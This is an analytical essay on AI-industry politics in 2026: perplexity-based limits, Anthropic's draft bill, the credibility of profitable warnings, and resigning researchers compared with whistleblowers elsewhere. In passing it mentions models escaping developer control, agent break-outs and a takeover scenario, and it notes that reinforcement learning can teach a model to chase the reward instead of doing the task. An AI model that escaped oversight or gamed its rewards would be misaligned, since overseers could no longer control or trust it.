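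Pachocki also published the scores of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more about OpenAI's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kokotajlo, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, thanked him and said this was more than Anthropic had done.

The scores also showed the idea's main weakness, which is that a limit set at GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of the progress between them had come from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and split text into pieces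 differently.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the problem using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov was not sure of, a strict limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put far more effort into everything else.

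Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He thought pretraining loss was an excellent research tool but had three drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That could make models less safe as well as more capable, since a model that practises for rewards can learn to chase the reward instead of doing the task properly.

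Two competitors released data that companies normally keep secret, within about two weeks of each other. Kaplan said he was "responding in kind", so one company's disclosure led to the other's. But neither had yet accepted a limit. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin noted, they did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

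### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, between Amodei's two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the bill's terms.

Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have counted. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model. The bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of California's SB 53, which Anthropic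 had endorsed a year earlier. State laws on child safety and civil rights would have stayed in force.

The draft would have required independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and tell it about any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would not have needed a licence, and AI companies could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it let evaluators certify themselves and made it much harder to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

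Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department and the Pentagon had used their powers against it that year. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would also have overridden some state laws.

But the draft was poorly suited to the danger Amodei himself had warned of in September, that a group of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. A court could easily decide that a danger that far away was not imminent, and by the time it became imminent, the model might already have escaped. The Hugging Face attack also did far too little damage to have met the draft's thresholds.

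Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the pre-emption clause, whose wording was "not precise enough". This covered only one of the objections. But Amodei's November essay differed from the draft on nearly every point critics had attacked.

| | Draft bill published in October | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a specified catastrophe | Unacceptable risk to the public, including from training or internal use |
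| Who would decide | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Who would test models | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| State laws | Overrides some | States free to go further in most areas |

In the essay, Amodei described federal law as "primarily" a "floor rather than a ceiling", and said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He also wrote that he had "publicly fought against" the ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. That is true, but he was willing then to let a federal transparency law replace state rules. He had therefore moved towards the critics' view since 2025 as well as since October.

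The backlash probably contributed to this, since advocates had demanded most of these changes six weeks earlier. Most of the named critics were lawyers, campaigners and journalists, not builders. The midterm elections may also have mattered. Power in Washington was about to shift, as Lotz noted, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing, so a bill overriding state laws had become harder to pass. However, an essay is easier to write than a bill, and Amodei's phrase "most areas" leaves open which state laws Anthropic would still want Congress to override.

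## How audiences judge warnings from people who profit from AI

Dario Amodei's November essay asked Congress for strict rules on AI companies 11 days after his own had begun selling about $81 billion of shares to the public. People who distrust him can explain almost any warning he gives as a way of making money. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. Saying that a product could threaten the world tells customers that it is powerful.
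2. Investors pay more for a share in powerful technology.
3. Talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm that AI products already do.
4. Frightened legislators write rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot.
5. AI companies therefore have reason to issue warnings whether or not they believe them.

Few critics rely on all of these claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

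### Whether fear sells AI

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A technology insider quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called the company's warnings hype designed to help it corner the market. OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2 in 2019.

Leaders of some of the companies that earned the most from AI have played down its dangers, which is evidence against the idea that frightening people sells it. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who covers the industry, compared what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called it a risk. Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared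 AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so reassurance evidently did not hurt its sales.

Zuckerberg even seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

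But these companies already had plenty of customers. A start-up needs attention more than Nvidia does, and fear may be a good way to get it, so it helps to look at what founders said before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman warned that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. The timing is some evidence that he believed it, though by May he was already proposing an AI laboratory to Musk.

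Altman sounded more optimistic about AI as OpenAI grew. Shortly before his dismissal in November 2023, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei also sounded more optimistic that October, in a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out. The newsletter's explanation is that growing companies come under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though the two men may have changed their minds. One reader suggested, less generously, that Altman had used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient, and the public statements are consistent with either explanation.

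Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings increase sales of AI products. The closest evidence concerns Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular* (2026) reported that Americans who had barely heard of the company rushed to download its app and pay for subscriptions. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, treated the dispute as public relations. However, the new customers were responding to the company's stand against the government rather than to a warning, and its popularity had already been rising for three months.

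A reputation for responsibility seems to be worth money. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* described OpenAI as trying to win back some of the moral high ground that Anthropic appeared to occupy, as the two competed for public opinion and business customers. That competition gives companies a reason to appear careful, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to appear dangerous.

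### Warnings before a share sale

OpenAI and Anthropic announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers to list their shares. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP story in The Star, reports that they sharpened their warnings that month about AI systems that could design their successors. Anthropic proposed a way to suspend frontier development worldwide, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.

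Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, said this talk struck him as "pre-IPO marketing". He thought the companies were trying to calm a public backlash against AI, not boast about their power. The timing does look convenient, but OpenAI had been asking for an international authority since 2023, long before the filing.

A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to warn. American securities law requires it to tell investors about the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it conceals one. These disclosures can be accurate, but they are poor evidence of private fears, because lawyers will insist on them whether or not executives are worried.

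No one knows whether warnings raise an AI company's share price. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares knew about its warnings, but also about its revenue, products and competitors. Separating these influences would take many comparable announcements, and by early December Anthropic had been public for only about two weeks.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks warnings about AI benefit companies mainly by distracting people. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies that met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence against cigarettes. He argues that AI executives have found a better tactic. By emphasising a future disaster, they make discrimination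 and deepfakes look minor and present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a change in official language. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but the Commission's president quoted the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months later. But the act became law in 2024, and the Commission did not formally propose delaying and loosening parts of it until November 2025, over two years after the speech. The release of ChatGPT between the 2021 documents and the speech also gave officials their own reasons to worry about more powerful systems.

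Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about different risks.

The headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people worry less about one AI risk when they worry more about another.

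The experiments cannot show what years of such headlines do. They also measured concern, while many critics are talking about money, research posts and legislators' time, which are more limited. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that researchers who study present harms feel the extinction debate has distracted regulators and funders, but that others dispute whether resources have shifted to extinction risk. They also note that people focused on present harms and people focused on extinction support many of the same policies, including stronger regulation. An audit, for example, can check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

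Nobody seems to have measured how much time or money legislators and funders would have given to present harms without the extinction warnings. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both present harms and extinction risk. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told AFP that the real danger was already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. She could be right that these harms matter most even if extinction warnings don't divert time or money from them.

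### David Sacks and regulatory capture

The best-known version of the complaint about regulation came from David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people were right to be afraid of AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. By June 2026 the phrase had spread widely through the industry and the administration, The Star reported, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun was making similar arguments.

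Regulatory capture is a respectable theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Capture usually works through fixed costs. If complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half.

Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense. He also cited SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. When Anthropic later circulated its own federal bill, critics complained that it was too weak. If the company had wanted to burden its rivals with regulation, it would presumably have written a stricter bill.

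Sacks's argument works better for a licensing system. If every new frontier model needs government approval, the companies that already have safety teams, lawyers and contacts in Washington will get it more easily than a newcomer, even if the approval process also prevents disasters. Doescher makes a version of Sacks's argument in an October 2026 column, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. He argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

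Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI start-ups, and LeCun had worked for Meta, which opposed strict rules. If a financial interest is enough to dismiss Amodei, it is also enough to dismiss them and almost everyone else who understands the industry.

### How a warning can be sincere and profitable

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as an example. American Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this comparison to AI, casting the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers.

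People who warn about AI can be sincere and also profit from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with founders who feared that a less careful company would build powerful AI first. That fear led them into a business where expressing it may be profitable. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the concern with the founders in private, told The Obsolete Newsletter that it was usually genuine. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible.

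A listener should conclude less from a profitable warning than many critics suggest. If sincere and insincere executives benefit equally from warning the public, hearing a warning should not change her estimate of how many are sincere. That estimate should fall only if insincere executives are more likely to warn than sincere ones. A profitable warning is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

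Audiences can learn more from actions that put a person's own money at risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which he expected to cost most of his family's wealth. They can also turn to people with less to gain, such as Yoshua Bengio, who does not run an AI company and has warned of extinction too.

### What psychologists found about speaking against one's interest

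Psychologists have studied how audiences respond to a speaker's interests since long before AI companies existed. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students what looked like a newspaper interview about the courts. The speaker was either Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, a career criminal, or a respected public official expressing the same views. In one version the speaker wanted stricter courts, and in the other he wanted more lenient ones.

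When the criminal argued for leniency, which would have helped him, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. People believed him when he seemed to be arguing against his own interest, even though they had no reason to trust him in general.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how people judge a speaker who takes an unexpected position. Their participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some had learned that the speaker had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, so his position surprised them. These participants thought he was less biased and changed their opinions more than those who had expected his position.

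The researchers distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. A speaker with a *reporting bias* may know the truth but prefer not to tell it, perhaps because his audience would dislike it. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* says what he believes, but his background has distorted his view. An AI researcher who forfeits shares counters the suspicion of reporting bias, but he may still have a knowledge bias if he has spent years among colleagues who all expect a catastrophe.

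Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found in 1995 that people who do not usually enjoy thinking hard examined an argument less closely when its source seemed honest. Some listeners may therefore accept weak arguments from someone who resigns dramatically, even though they would have questioned the same arguments from a chief executive.

Suspicion may not last either. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss attributed the same articles to trusted or distrusted sources. Readers were told, for example, that an article about atomic submarines came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% of readers moved towards an article's position when they trusted the source, against 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the figures were 12% and 14%, probably because people remembered the claim better than who had made it. Later researchers found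 that distrust fades in this way only under certain conditions.

These experiments are a limited guide to AI warnings. The early ones mostly used students, who read a short text by a speaker they could not question and gave their opinions soon afterwards. The speaker's interest was also clear. Everyone understood that a criminal would prefer lenient courts, but people disagree about whether an AI executive gains or loses by predicting disaster. Walster's results suggest that a distrusted executive would persuade people who think the warning hurts the company and put off people who think it is advertising.

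### What the polls leave out

AI companies start with little trust. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew separately surveyed 1,013 AI experts, and 55% gave the same answer. That share was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies.

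Gallup and Bentley University got a similar result from about 3,000 American adults in May 2025. 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Neither poll measured whether people believed companies' warnings. Someone who thinks a company is irresponsible might well believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

The polls also group executives and employees together as "companies". In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in a wider range of groups to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence, and Facebook ranked lowest. This suggests that an independent scientist's warning would carry more weight than an executive's, but the survey predates ChatGPT and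 measured trust in developers, not in people giving warnings.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested how audiences judge warnings from people who profit from AI. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the same warning and randomly attributing it to a chief executive, an employee who had forfeited shares, an employee who had kept them, or a professor with no stake. They could then measure belief in the danger separately from trust in the speaker, and repeat the questions a month later. Until someone does this, claims that the public regards executives' warnings as self-serving, or that it trusts whistleblowers more, are guesses.

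Scientists with no financial ties to AI companies may also be rarer than such an experiment would imply. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, depended on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The next wave of such funding, which Stan put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies' share listings. An outside critic may therefore benefit indirectly from the success of the companies he criticises. This interest would normally soften his criticism, so it is a poor explanation for a harsh warning.

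Some commentators think the public has believed the warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders now seem baffled by this. Americans have become more hostile to the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". But 77% were worried about higher electricity prices, which is reason enough to oppose data centres even for people who don't fear that AI will cause extinction.

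### Jacob Coxon's money and motives

Jacob Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in the post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The next day he told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any equity vested.

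If he had waited, his first shares would have vested in about early November, shortly before Anthropic's share sale. He didn't know the exact date of the sale, but it was widely known that the company was preparing for one. The value of what he gave up is not public, and he had not yet earned it, whereas Kokotajlo risked equity he already owned. Still, leaving two months early suggests that he had a reason not to wait.

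Coxon kept equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so he might have gained from a warning that damaged only Anthropic. But he accused both companies, and the laws his warning encouraged would have applied to both. His remaining shares would probably have lost value if investors had thought Congress would slow the whole industry.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought that giving up his Anthropic shares protected the researcher from the charge of profiting from the coming listing. But she objected that his post contained no documents, named no irresponsible leaders and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing secret.

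Coxon might reply that confidentiality agreements prevent former employees from publishing what they saw. But he also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would under pressure. So his claim that neither company was "acting responsibly" is a judgment about the race itself. His sacrifice is good evidence that he sincerely believes this, but it can't show that he is right.

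Other critics attacked Coxon's publicity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, and that he would now have more career choices than the week before. He told *Wired* that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing organisation. His fame is a benefit that should be weighed against what he lost, but he could not easily have predicted it, because earlier resignations had attracted far less attention.

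Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) made a more serious allegation. Citing unnamed sources, it claimed that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. The firm represents many prominent advocates of AI safety. One source said it had also arranged interviews in advance for another of them, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The conservative site RedState repeated the story in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026).

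If the sources are right and Coxon knew about the arrangement, he misled people about his independence, which is a fair reason to trust him less on matters only he can confirm. Hiring a publicist is otherwise normal for someone who wants to be heard. His main claim, that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, did not depend on his word, because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had supported it publicly. Their colleague Joe Benton also called his account "broadly accurate".

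Coxon's forfeited equity probably does not explain why his post spread, because the post already had over 115 million views by the time Mills reported what he had given up. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with Jan Leike's very similar criticism of OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days.

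Lichtenberg thinks that anger over data centres had made the public more receptive. Coxon credited the summer's break-outs by AI agents. Both explanations are plausible, and luck may have mattered too. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it. True and false claims can spread equally well this way, so a hundred million views don't show that viewers had good reasons to believe Coxon.

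### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. Signatories of the new statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not.

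According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime sceptic of AI doom; and Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

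Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose support for a position is persuasive because others in their camp don't usually share it. Many of the signatories fit this description, but they may have signed for opposite reasons. A safety researcher could sign because they thought Anthropic was ignoring its own true warnings, and an accelerationist because they thought the warnings were false and Anthropic was exploiting them. So the range of signatories is stronger evidence that Anthropic looked inconsistent than that its models were dangerous.

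The organisers presumably chose the date to get attention, as critics accuse AI companies of doing. Most signatories risked little, but they also had no obvious way to profit. It was a sensible week to question whether the company deserved its reputation, because investors were about to decide whether to trust it with their money.

The statement did not visibly hurt the sale. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported. Within a week the price had fallen below $83, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune. Between those two points, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. Investors evidently did not punish the delay for long, but there was so much other news about AI that the share price is weak evidence of what they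 thought of either the statement or the delay.

In February, Anthropic had already answered the complaint about pausing, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would only help less careful ones. Amodei partly accepted the charge of racing when he admitted in his essay of 30 November that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

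## What separates dissent that worked from dissent that did not

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a larger audience than almost any earlier warning by a builder, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December 2026. With a much smaller audience, a former OpenAI employee and a journalist got OpenAI to abandon its exit agreements in six days in May 2024. The main cases differ in what people asked for, whom they asked, what they could prove and what they could do if refused.

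| Case | Request | Could the target grant it? | Documents or corroboration | Cost to speakers | Leverage | Outside shock | Did a change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone distraction, 2013–18 | Specific features | Yes, alone | Harris's slides; other insiders' statements | Harris left Google | Investors with $2 billion of Apple shares | Cambridge Analytica | Yes, as optional tools |
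| Weapons letters, 2015–17 | A ban, later softened | Only by consensus of states | Expert signatures | Almost none | Almost none | None obvious | No ban |
| Project Maven, 2018 | End one contract; renounce weapons work | Yes, alone | Press reports, leaked emails | About a dozen jobs | Over 4,000 signatures from staff | Press exposure | Contract ended; pledge lasted under seven years |
| Gebru protest, 2020 | An explanation; academic freedom | Yes, alone | A research paper | Gebru's job | Nearly 2,700 signatures from staff | None obvious | New staff procedures; duration unclear |
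| Pause letter, 2023 | Six-month halt above GPT-4 | Only jointly | Expert signatures | Almost none | Almost none | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | No pause |
| Leike, 2024 | A change of culture | Yes, in principle | Colleagues confirmed the chip shortage | His job | Little after leaving | Board crisis | A safety committee he had not requested |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Drop named terms | Yes, alone | The contracts themselves | Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth | Angry staff | Leike's exit, other bad press | No known reversal |
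| Right to Warn, 2024 | Four principles | Mostly | 13 insiders | Low for most | Little | The exit agreements | Partly; some protections became law |
| Yara AI, 2025 | Close his own product | Yes | Incidents elsewhere | A chance of investment | Full control | Lawsuits, OpenAI's figures | Yes, for Yara only |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Two limits on use | Yes, alone | Contract wording | Possibly billions in revenue | Weak; rivals were available | None obvious | Not with Anthropic; OpenAI's contract changed |
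| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Tools for a joint slowdown | Only with other countries | Over 1,100 insiders | Low | Little | Hugging Face attack | Nothing enacted |
| Coxon, 2026 | No particular law or rule | Unclear | Colleagues agreed; no documents | Unvested shares | Little after leaving | Hugging Face attack | No law; company changes had other causes too |

### Four pairs

Daniel Kokotajlo's dissent over OpenAI's exit terms worked even though he at first acted alone, while the pause letter failed despite its specific demand and thousands of signatures. OpenAI could drop the terms without anyone else's agreement, and would lose only some protection from former employees' criticism. A company that paused training alone would have fallen behind its competitors. Kelsey Piper's sources also had the contracts, and a document Sam Altman had signed was much harder for him to dispute than a forecast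 about future AI.

The concession was easy enough for Anthropic to copy. In a statement posted in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, it acknowledged that its own routine use of such terms "conflicts with our mission".

The Maven protest and the Pentagon dispute were both about limits on military AI, and in each the target could have met the demand without anyone else's agreement. Google's managers needed their engineers, who could easily find other jobs, and dropping the work meant giving up little revenue. Even the $250 million a year executives hoped to earn from such work was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic, by contrast, was one of several suppliers, and the Pentagon had a replacement within hours.

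In both disputes the objectors changed who did the work, but there is little sign that they changed what the military could do. Google's employees later lost much of their bargaining power. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes the recent erosion of that power across the industry especially to AI. Employers have less reason to fear engineers stopping work if AI can do more of it.

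Joe Braidwood needed almost no one's agreement to close Yara AI. OpenAI had far more users and investors to satisfy, and angry customers soon made it restore GPT-4o in August 2025. But the largest chatbot companies did change their products for teenagers, so size alone does not explain which companies change. The parents who sued them had chat logs, a specific remedy to request and a court that could order it. Braidwood had none of these to use against another company, and competitors have no reason to follow a builder who only sets an example.

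Coxon and Jan Leike are the closest comparison, since both resigned from a leading company and accused it of putting the race ahead of safety. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's. Coxon's timing was also better, because the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had published a widely read account of the Hugging Face attack in August. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) counts dozens of politicians around the world who called for new rules after Coxon spoke.

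The extra attention led to surprisingly little change. A safety committee followed Leike's resignation and embedded evaluators followed Coxon's, but neither man had specifically asked for these measures. The evaluators are probably the more useful measure, and Coxon may have sped up their introduction, although Dario Amodei gave other reasons for it.

Amodei also said, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. Coxon had accused Anthropic of taking part in a dangerous race. Amodei could accept most of that without having anything specific to correct, whereas a company caught with an embarrassing contract can correct the contract.

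### What the successes had in common

Companies usually made lasting changes when they could act alone and without giving up much, as with Apple's and Google's screen-time tools, the Maven contract and OpenAI's exit terms. How much a company had to give up also helps explain how long a change lasted. OpenAI had no more to gain from silencing former employees after 2024 than before, and resuming the practice would have been humiliating. Google's weapons pledge meant giving up more potential business every year as military spending on AI grew, and the company dropped it in 2025.

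Evidence that the company could not deny also helped, but was not enough. Insiders backed up Leike's complaint about computing power, but keeping its promise to provide that power would have left OpenAI with fewer chips for its products.

Several traits that people admire in dissenters appear in both successful and unsuccessful dissent. Kokotajlo risked a fortune and succeeded. Coxon, Leike, Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski gave up jobs, but none of them got the main thing they wanted. A sacrifice doesn't make the request any easier to grant. Outside shocks drew attention to the pause letter and to Coxon, but companies and legislators still had to decide whether to accept the drawbacks of doing what was asked.

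Requests that are unlikely to succeed can still be worth making. A pause might do far more to prevent a catastrophe than rewriting a severance contract. A campaign for a treaty with a 2% chance of success is better than a campaign for a modest rule with a 50% chance if the treaty would do more than 25 times as much good. A failed request can also change what people are willing to discuss, as the pause letter probably did.

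### Whistleblowers in other industries

*A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, defines whistleblowing as disclosure to people or organisations that the speaker believes can stop the wrongdoing. A post on X meets this definition only loosely, but former OpenAI employees met it when they wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the company's restructuring.

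*Effective Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1995) called research on which whistleblowers succeed "woefully absent" and offered a theory for others to test. It counted whistleblowing as effective if the reported practice stopped within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure. A survey study, *What Difference Can One Person Make?* (2005), found that effectiveness depended on how much the organisation relied on the whistleblower and on the wrongdoing. The whistleblower's demographic characteristics did not predict effectiveness.

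This fits the AI cases well. OpenAI did not rely on its exit clauses, but every frontier company relies on training stronger models. It also suggests that resigning has a disadvantage, because a company no longer depends on someone who has left. However, most whistleblowing research concerns conduct that is illegal or plainly improper, such as theft or harassment, and training a powerful model is neither.

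The best numbers on who exposes wrongdoing come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with over $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7%. Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence through their work.

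The researchers looked for whoever first exposed a scandal, who was not always the person the public remembered. They credited the exposure of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the story was already coming out when her evidence emerged. Coxon's role in the events of 2026 was arguably similar, since the Hugging Face attack came first.

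Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. That figure is based on only about 20 people, since employees exposed roughly 37 of the frauds and remained anonymous in 45% of those. It probably understates the risk of retaliation, because employees who expected the worst would have kept quiet.

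Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

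AI employees have nearly the opposite incentive. Nobody pays them for revealing that a legal product is dangerous, and they often own shares that could lose value if the public believed them. Protection from retaliation may not make up for this. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress gave employees in 2002 changed how many frauds they exposed, although their data end in 2004. California's SB 53 gives some AI safety staff similar protection but no reward.

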